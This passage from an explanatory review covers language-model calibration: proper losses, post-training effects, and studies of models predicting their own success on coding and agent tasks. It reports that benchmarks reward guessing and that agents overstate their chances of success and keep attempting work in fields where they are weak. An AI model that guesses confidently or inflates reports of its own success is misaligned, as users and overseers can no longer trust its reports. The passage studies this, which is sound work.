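3. It survives post-training.
4. It extends to a number that the model states about its own success.

### Why cross-entropy rewards true probabilities

Suppose a base model often gives 70% to one token and 30% to another, but the first token follows in only 60% of those cases. Its average loss in those cases is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696 nats. If it gave the first token 60% and the second 40%, its loss would be 0.673 nats. As with Model Y earlier, recalibration alone would lower this loss by 0.023 nats, using the rule "wherever you would give 70%, give 60%".

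Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turn this observation into a theorem about yes/no forecasts. For any strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for replacing its probabilities with others would lower its average loss. If the forecaster is calibrated, 70% of the cases it gives a 70% chance turn out to be "yes", so 70% is already the best single forecast for those cases. If it isn't calibrated, replacing each probability with the actual frequency of "yes" among the cases given that probability lowers the loss.

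Under the theorem, a model can have a much higher loss than the best possible forecaster and still be calibrated, provided that it can't reduce that loss just by relabelling its probabilities.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version that allows only gradual adjustments, which a neural network could plausibly carry out. With squared-error loss, the best such adjustment would reduce the loss by at least the square of the calibration error, so a small error may add very little loss. Cross-entropy behaves similarly in the example above, where the 10-point error adds 0.023 nats but giving 61% instead of 60% would add only 0.0002. Correcting large errors therefore lowers the loss much more than correcting small ones.

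These theorems give conditions equivalent to calibration, but they don't guarantee that training will meet them. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve. Suppose half the items are type 0, spread evenly along a line from −3 to 1, and half are type 1, spread evenly from −1 to 3. Where the two ranges overlap, the true chance of type 1 is 50%. But the S-shaped curve with the lowest cross-entropy rises through the overlap, reaching about 80% just below position 1. A forecaster that always gave 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

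Deep neural networks can represent far more adjustments than logistic regression can. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a network could make a simple correction with a few extra layers, so a well-trained network shouldn't have any large, easy corrections left to make. This assumption about training is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

The correction also has to lower the loss on new data, whereas training directly lowers only the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Those classifiers had fitted their small training datasets almost perfectly. Language models trained on most of their text only once have nearly equal training and held-out losses, so the problem should be smaller for them. If this explanation is right, training a language model on the same text many times could worsen its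 calibration even while its training loss kept falling.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar argument for whole texts. It takes all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compares how often the model generates them with how often they occur in the training data. If the two frequencies differ, scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down would lower the loss, so training should bring the frequencies together. The argument covers only one threshold, so it doesn't show that the model is calibrated at every level of confidence.

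### From tokens to answers

On a multiple-choice question, a single token such as "B" can be the whole answer, so calibrated token probabilities are enough to give calibrated confidence in the answer. But a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability that it starts with "The" doesn't measure how strongly it favours Paris over Lyon.

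*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's confidence by sampling. The researchers ask the model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

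The same reasoning about easy corrections applies to these groups. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but answers only 60% of them correctly, it could lower its loss by making every wording of its favoured answer a little less probable. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

They assume, but don't prove, that pretraining makes such corrections when a model can easily learn them. An earlier theorem partly supports this assumption. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, the best network in a class of slightly larger ones would improve little if those corrections were applied to it. But the theorem is about the best network in the class, which may not be the one that training finds.

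Nakkiran and colleagues also need to know when a correction is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token to make answers meaning Paris less common. It can do this only if it can already predict how often each opening will lead to such an answer. The researchers prove that a small circuit could make the correction if it received those predictions at every point in the answer. They haven't proved that training would find such a circuit, and they call the whole mechanism a conjecture.

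The conjecture implies that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give, and in what proportions, even if it can't identify the correct one. This condition should hold for a short factual answer, but it may fail when a model works through a problem in writing (chain of thought) and its final answer depends on steps it hasn't yet written.

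#### What the sampling experiment found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, both base and post-trained, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with a chain of thought.

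Each prompt contained five worked examples in the required style. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They extracted the final answer from each response and, where necessary, used another language model to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. They ran more than 650 evaluations. They measured error with a smoothed version of expected calibration error, so 0.02 means a typical gap of about 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

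Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The table gives the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Version and answer style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
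| Post-trained, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The errors of about 0.95 call for some caution. A model can have an error that large only by giving almost the same answer in every sample and almost always being wrong. Some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a phrase. The researchers discarded those long responses, so the remaining ones may be unusual. But the errors of about 0.5 on full sentences are also very large.

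To test this explanation directly, the researchers added a small trainable component to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how often the original model would give each final answer. When the component learned this easily, the original model was usually well calibrated. The cases with both poor predictions and high calibration error were the chain-of-thought answers and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This fits the proposed mechanism, but 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset can't rule out other explanations.

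#### Conditions on the result

Chain of thought made the base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. If it were right on every question and appeared in 60% of the samples, the model would be underconfident by 40 points about that answer. But 60% would be an accurate forecast for a single attempt, because a single sample would be right 60% of the time.

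For a calibrated model, the difference can be in the opposite direction. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives one 70% of the time and the other 30%. If each answer is correct as often as the model gives it, the most common answer is right 70% of the time, but a single sample is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The confidence in this experiment therefore predicts how often a model is right when it answers many times and takes a vote, so a developer who wants to know how often a single attempt will succeed needs a different number.

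The accuracy of a model's confidence also depends on temperature, a setting that makes its sampling more or less predictable. Nakkiran and colleagues used temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, software squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a choice between two tokens at 70% and 30% becomes 84% and 16%. The favoured answer is still right as often, but the sampled confidence is now too high. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticize methods that rely on a fixed temperature and add that earlier work on confidence in meanings mostly measured discrimination and neglected calibration.

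A more basic limit is that cross-entropy calibrates a model to what people write, even when it's false. If 60% of the texts that answer a certain question repeat a popular misconception, a model that predicts the text perfectly will assign the misconception a probability of 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though they didn't test it.

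A model that is calibrated over all text could still be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another, because the errors can cancel out. To correct both, the model has to tell the two kinds apart. That is easy for trivia and mathematics, but could be much harder for two programming tasks that look alike and differ in difficulty.

### When answers get longer

A base model has much more opportunity to drift from human text when it writes an essay or a program than when it writes a phrase or sentence, because it is continuing more of its own text. Its next-token probabilities can therefore be calibrated on human text without being calibrated on the text it produces.

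*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* measures this drift. A model is entropy-calibrated if its entropy, the average uncertainty of its choices while generating text, equals its loss on human text. The researchers gave models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. The models continued each text for up to 1,024 tokens. Their entropy was well above their loss on the human versions, and the gap grew as the text got longer.

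Larger models did little better on ordinary text. The researchers fitted power laws to the gap and found exponents of around −0.05 for articles and stories and −0.3 for code. Reducing the gap tenfold would require 10 billion times the scale with an exponent of −0.1, and about 2,000 times with −0.3. Held-out loss can therefore keep improving with scale while the drift hardly changes.

The proposed explanation is that a model behaves normally until it generates a token that it saw only once in training, after which it predicts poorly what comes next. Larger training sets contain more rare tokens, so the chance of generating one falls slowly as the training set grows. If the frequency of the token with rank *i* is proportional to 1/*i*^α, this chance is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. The exponent is close to zero for ordinary text, where α is close to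 1, and about −0.33 for code, where α is about 1.5. These predictions roughly match the measured exponents, although three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

The drift shows that calibrated predictions of human text don't guarantee calibrated behaviour over hundreds of tokens the model generates itself. It doesn't directly contradict the results on short answers, because entropy calibration concerns all the choices in a text, including its wording, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in one final answer.

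Developers can reduce the drift by sampling at a lower temperature, but this raises the loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* proves that a procedure could calibrate the entropy without raising the loss if another model could accurately predict how much uncertainty would follow each possible token. The procedure requires a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so it is impractical.

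### What post-training changes

The argument for calibration depends on minimizing cross-entropy or another proper loss, but much post-training uses other objectives. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards correct answers and gives nothing for incorrect ones, so a confident mistake earns the same reward as an uncertain one.

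Suppose there are two plausible answers to each of many questions, and the likelier one is right 60% of the time. If a model gives the likelier answer with probability q, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, where the model always gives the likelier answer, while cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6. In this example, a calibrated model that samples once is right 52% of the time, and reinforcement learning can raise that to 60%. But the model's sampled confidence is then 100%, which makes it overconfident by 40 points.

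In a well-known early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions against how often the model was right, before and after post-training. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was less so. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots as evidence that calibration comes from training on cross-entropy and can disappear when developers train for something else.

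Nakkiran and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained further on example answers, also with cross-entropy, and a version that had that training followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't use a proper loss. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the training objective matters more for calibration than whether a model is an assistant, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

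Post-training doesn't worsen every measure of calibration. In the Qwen3 results, the post-trained models had smaller calibration errors than the base models when they used a chain of thought. The base models were underconfident there, and reinforcement learning tends to make answers more consistent, which may have corrected some of the error. The proposed mechanism gives no reason to expect good calibration after such training, but it doesn't rule it out.

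The effect on long text is similar. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* finds that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text. In the largest models, entropy fell from above the loss to below it, so they were still miscalibrated but were now too sure of their choices. The lower entropy helps explain how assistants can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift.

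#### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose between models by their scores on benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can't lower a model's score, so a model that guesses whenever it is uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The researchers reviewed ten popular evaluations and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit.

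"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above t. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points by answering, so it should decline. With a 95% chance, it would average 0.5 points and should answer.

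The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the overconfidence in post-trained models comes from benchmark scoring. Guessing is also different from overconfidence. A student who guesses on an exam may know that the answer is probably wrong. A model could likewise answer every question and still give an accurate probability that each answer is correct, but a benchmark that marks only the answers doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

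*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses pretrained models to correct the confidence of their post-trained versions. This correction would be of little use if post-training normally preserved calibration.

### A number the model writes

Even a perfectly calibrated base model might give inaccurate numbers when asked about its own success. So far, confidence has meant a probability that a researcher calculates from the model's output. But when a model writes "I am 80% sure", the 80 is a token, and pretraining scores it like any other token. The loss is low if the model predicts the number that the author of the text wrote, whether or not that number matches the model's own chance of success.

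Pretraining text contains almost no record of how the model being trained performs, because people wrote the text before the model existed. The text may include results from earlier models, but their abilities differ from the new model's. Lowering the loss therefore does very little to train the model to make accurate statements about itself. If one token in a billion did record the model's results, and the model went from giving those tokens a 1% chance to predicting them perfectly, its average loss would fall by less than 5 billionths of a nat.

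This is an inference from how pretraining works, not an experimental finding. Nakkiran and colleagues did not study confidence that a model states in words, so their results can't confirm or refute the inference.

Commenters discussed the difference between the two kinds of confidence under the post *are language models good at making predictions* on LessWrong, an online forum. One would have expected calibrated results from sampling many endings to a story and counting how often an event occurs. If the model instead writes a number, the number's accuracy seems to depend on whether the forecasts in its training text were accurate. Another commenter, justinpombrio, noted that if people conventionally rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a base model would too. A model with a 96% chance of success would then write 100%, even if its other probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

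The commenters were puzzled because the numbers under discussion had turned out to be fairly well calibrated. Low loss may not explain this, but other things could. People write less confidently about some subjects than others, and a model may learn from them which questions tend to be hard. It may also be able to use information about its own answers. The extra component in the GSM8K experiment could often predict a base model's answers from the question, so the model's activations probably contained some of the necessary information. But the component had to be trained to make those predictions, and it is unclear why pretraining would teach a model to use the same information to choose the number after "my confidence is".

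Developers can link a model's stated confidence to its results in post-training, by comparing the two and rewarding accurate confidence. That accuracy would then come from the extra training, so a low pretraining loss would not be evidence of it.

### A calibrated model can be a weak one

Even if all four premises held, calibration wouldn't make a model competent. A model that solves 20% of its tasks and gives each a 20% chance of success is perfectly calibrated. Another that solves 90% and gives each a 99% chance is overconfident by 9 points, but solves four and a half times as many.

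Nakkiran and colleagues found the same separation in real models. When base models answered open questions without a chain of thought, their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, so the result may depend on the kind of question.

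A calibrated base model may even have to make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. They show that, under simplified assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A system that answered from a fixed list and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

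Accurate confidence is still useful for measuring competence, because a developer can estimate a model's success rate from its average confidence, without an answer key. For the three Qwen3 base models, average confidence in phrase and sentence answers was within about 3 points of their accuracy on OpenMathInstruct-2. The experiment with the added component suggests that a developer could check when to trust such an estimate by testing whether the model can predict its own answers, which doesn't require an answer key either.

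But this estimate applies to a base model that answers briefly, many times, and takes the most common answer. Most people use post-trained models, often with long reasoning and a single attempt. Before relying on such a model's confidence, a developer has to mark some of that model's answers to see how often they are right at each level of confidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from multiple-choice practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

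## How accurately models predict their own success

Researchers have compared many post-trained models' confidence estimates with their actual results. The findings differ partly because "self-assessment" can mean several things. It can mean the probability of an answer, read from the model's output, the model's stated confidence in a finished answer, or its estimate before attempting a task. It can also mean a prediction about a whole set of tasks, such as getting 15 of the next 20 questions right.

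A model can do well on one test of self-knowledge and badly on another. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), this variety of methods helps explain why studies disagree about whether models can recognise the limits of their knowledge. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* gives an example using 2,487 questions from US medical exams. All the models stated confidence above 80%, in multiples of 5, whether their answers were right or wrong. The probabilities they assigned to their answers were mostly high too, but right answers were significantly more likely than wrong ones to have a probability above 80%. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that their stated confidence left out.

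An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), tested whether models could judge if a proposed answer was true and whether they could predict if they knew the answer to a question at all. The researchers called the second estimate P(IK), for "probability that I know", and later work still uses both questions. The models predicted better than chance which questions they would answer correctly. But repairing a program is more complicated than knowing a fact, because the model may have to find the fault, edit several files and run tests. When it estimates its chance of success, it hasn't yet seen most of what the outcome will depend on.

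### Harder tests, more overconfidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' stated confidence with their accuracy on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. On easier sets, such as science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

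Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect, and it may have a simple statistical cause. Suppose a model's confidence changes only half as much as its accuracy from test to test, and the two match at 80%. The model will be 88% confident on a test where it scores 96%, which is 8 points too low, and 60% confident on a test where it scores 40%, which is 20 points too high. Because the same model can look underconfident or overconfident depending on the test, overconfidence figures from different benchmarks can't be used to rank models.

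Michael and colleagues devised LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%.

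| | Average confidence | Real probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.73 |

In LifeEval, the slope measures how much a model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. A model that gave the same confidence every time would have a slope of about 1, and Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996. Nearly all the models made guesses almost as good as possible, so the reasoning models differed from the others mainly in confidence. The reasoning models did very well, but LifeEval tests whether a model can work out a probability about the world. A model could calculate that someone's death is unlikely to fall within a given year and still badly misjudge its own ability to write a program.

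### Forecasts before the work begins

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models predict their own success at programming tasks. Their first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, they told the model not to solve it yet, warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The model attempted the task in a separate run.

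The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in models that have it, so that no model could write out a full solution before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe reasoning models under conditions in which people rarely use them.

Every model tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve. The researchers ordered the models in each family by their average score on four capability benchmarks. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each more capable model, and discrimination tended to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

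### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models would correct their estimates with experience, and whether they would act on those estimates. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code passed all its tests and cost $1 if it didn't. The prompt included the model's earlier decisions, code and results, along with an instruction to treat any failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

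The contracts came from 271 BigCodeBench tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can form 2^9 = 512 sequences, and the researchers used every one. (They adjusted the tasks for two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.) Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, and the expected profit per contract was

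$$\text{profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_s - a_f)$$

where a_s is the share of solvable contracts that the model accepted and a_f is the share of unsolvable ones. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, as does declining everything. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it accepted about half of those offered, the share a perfect forecaster would accept. Profits also rose greatly for the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. But every model remained overconfident, as its average estimate was above 50% even after it had failed about half of its contracts.

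The profitable models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their discrimination improved only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's didn't improve at all. Forecaster B, from the earlier example, shows how earnings can rise without better discrimination. It gave 90% to the five tasks it would solve and 80% to the five it would fail. If it accepts every contract above 50%, it takes all ten and earns nothing. If it raises its threshold to 85% without changing its estimates, it accepts only the five solvable ones and earns $5.

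Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the decisions were rational given the models' own estimates. A rational contractor with profit w accepts a contract when its estimate is above some threshold p, and is indifferent at the threshold itself:

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Here u(w) is the value the contractor places on having w dollars. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far accepts contracts only when it predicts a chance of success above 75%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) must be −3, so losing a dollar matters three times as much as gaining one. The researchers found the best-fitting threshold at each level of profit and used this equation to calculate u for each model.

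Nearly all decisions fitted a threshold, and every model's choices favored more money over less. The models were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that poor results came from estimates that were too high.

This is good evidence that the estimates predict behaviour, but weaker evidence that they cause it. The model wrote its estimate just before its decision, in the same short reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the estimate. The decisions of a model that accepts almost every task also fit a threshold almost perfectly, whatever its reasons for accepting. The tasks were also unusual in that each had been either solved by all the models or failed by all of them, so a model could have done well by recognising which tasks were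 generally hard, without knowing anything about its own abilities.

### Estimates during a long task

A model learns more about a long task as it works, so its estimates of its chance of success should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, using 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (a technical fault excluded the other). In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing body of code. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a Python script. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

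For most of the ten OpenAI and Claude models, the estimates didn't improve the way the researchers expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, distinguished successes from failures significantly better in their final estimates than in their estimates after the first tool call.

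In the early steps, the Sonnet models got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but they later became worse at it than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which opened a gap between the two groups. On tasks they would fail, it rose more slowly but kept rising, so the gap closed. Several of the models became somewhat better at distinguishing the two again when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work.

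Reasoning models did no better than the others, and in some cases did worse. This differs from the LifeEval results, probably because a model can calculate a life expectancy but can't calculate whether it has misunderstood a piece of software. The model also can't see the tests used to grade its work, so it may keep finding apparent signs of progress after choosing a wrong approach.

### Reviews of finished work

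*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success, so the "I" refers to the model rather than to the agent that attempted the task.

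Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and explore the code but couldn't run or change anything. After the work, it also saw the proposed changes, known as a patch. In another version of the review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
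| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The average estimates were all at least 20 points too high. The Brier scores for the nine combinations of model and method ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster with no information would get by answering 50% every time. Gemini's estimates before attempting the tasks were nearly all close to 100%, so they could hardly separate easy tasks from hard ones.

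All three models' estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although the later estimates drew on more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewing agent and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because a model might not identify the exact setting to change. The reviewing agent later gave an 82% chance to a neat patch that failed.

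The explanation is plausible, but 100 tasks are too few to establish that the difference exists. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All four intervals include 0.5, the AUROC expected from chance, and they overlap heavily. If timing made no difference, the results for three independent models would still all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time. The four OpenAI models whose final estimates improved on SWE-bench Verified are also evidence against a general rule.

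#### Doubt that carries no information

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates partway through the work.

| Share of the steps completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |

Confidence fell in all three models, which the researchers call "cold feet". Average confidence on successes stayed within 5 points of average confidence on failures throughout, so the drop gave an agent little basis for stopping early or asking for help. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it solved and 38 points on tasks it failed. Gemini is a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last of these checks.

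Claude's average estimate went from 31 points above its actual success rate to 10 points below it. The average was presumably almost exactly right at some moment in the second half of the work, but only because it passed the actual rate as it fell. Claude's AUROC was 0.52 at both of the later checks, so its estimates were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures.

Confidence fell here, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw it rise in the Sonnet models. The two experiments used different models, tasks and setups. In the earlier one, the agent doing the work estimated its own chances of success. Here the estimating agent had instructions to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt regardless of how the work was going.

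#### Looking for bugs, or just lowering the number

The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest calibration error of the three main methods in every model. The error fell from 0.42 under ordinary review to 0.30 for GPT, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A bug-finding review cost about 52 cents, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary one. In one task, which was to add an identifier to a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer approved a one-line patch with 85% confidence. The bug-finding reviewer correctly found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%.

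But a prompt can also improve calibration by lowering all of the model's estimates, because the original estimates were much too high. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the estimates fell on working and failing patches.

| | Fall on working patches | Fall on failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
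| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The prompt did little more than lower the numbers for GPT. With Gemini and Claude, it seems to have helped the reviewer find real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

If the estimates only need to be lowered, a formula can do it with less computation. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's estimates into probabilities, using tasks whose results are known. It reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But a low calibration error isn't impressive by itself, because someone who said 35% for every one of GPT's tasks would, like Forecaster A, have an error of zero. Platt scaling normally keeps the estimates in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

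The models' predictions were usually wrong even when all three agreed. Counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks when asked before the work whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Kaddour and colleagues also considered whether models are overconfident because they favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both models may have recognised that GPT's patches were better, as GPT's higher success rate suggests. Both were also overconfident about each other's patches, so favouring their own work can't be the main cause.

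### Tasks that combine two fields

Real tasks often require several skills, and a model that predicts its success at each skill fairly well may still misjudge its chance of completing the whole task. If a model has an 80% chance of getting one part of a task right and an independent 70% chance of getting the other right, its chance of getting both right is only 56%. A model that treats the whole task as about as hard as its parts will estimate about 75%.

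In *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), sixteen models estimated their chance of success on 112 tasks, each combining two of eight fields. Every model was overconfident, with average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%. The errors in their estimates were also larger on combined tasks than on a single field, by between 0.43 and 0.76, where 0 would mean no difference. The averages are easier to trust, because a measure that adds up errors task by task may exaggerate miscalibration. A model that attempts a task once scores either 0 or 1, so even a calibrated estimate of 50% differs from the result by 0.5.

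Wang then tested whether models use what they know about their weaknesses. Each model worked on two-part tasks and could answer each part itself, use a tool or hand the part to someone else. Earlier tests had identified each model's weak fields, mostly those where it scored below its own median. The table shows the "confident failure rate", the share of parts in weak fields that the model answered by itself and got wrong.

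| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its scores | 60.0% |
| The model sees its scores in each field | 60.5% |
| It also receives instructions on how to use them | 51.4% |
| Outside software enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Wang concludes that the main problem is control, because models that see their own scores still attempt work they are weak at. The evidence for this is mixed. A model that sees its scores but isn't told when to hand work over has no particular reason to do so, and instructions on when to hand it over did reduce failures. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, which stated the penalty for failure, the models' decisions closely followed their estimates of success.

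Part of the drop to 14.3% also comes from how the rate is measured, because a part that the model hands over can't count as a failure. Software that handed over every part in a weak field would have a rate of zero without solving anything. The model would have correctly answered 38.7% of the handed-over parts by itself.

A fairer measure is how often the work is done correctly, whether by the model or by whoever takes over. If whoever takes over is correct about half the time, overall success rises from 37.3% to 47.5%, by Wang's calculation. If they are correct 80% of the time, it rises by about 25 percentage points. Outside control therefore seems to help, but much less than might be expected from the headline reduction of 76%. The exact size of that reduction also calls for caution, because the paper, by a single independent researcher, gives it as 62% in places.

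### How people compare

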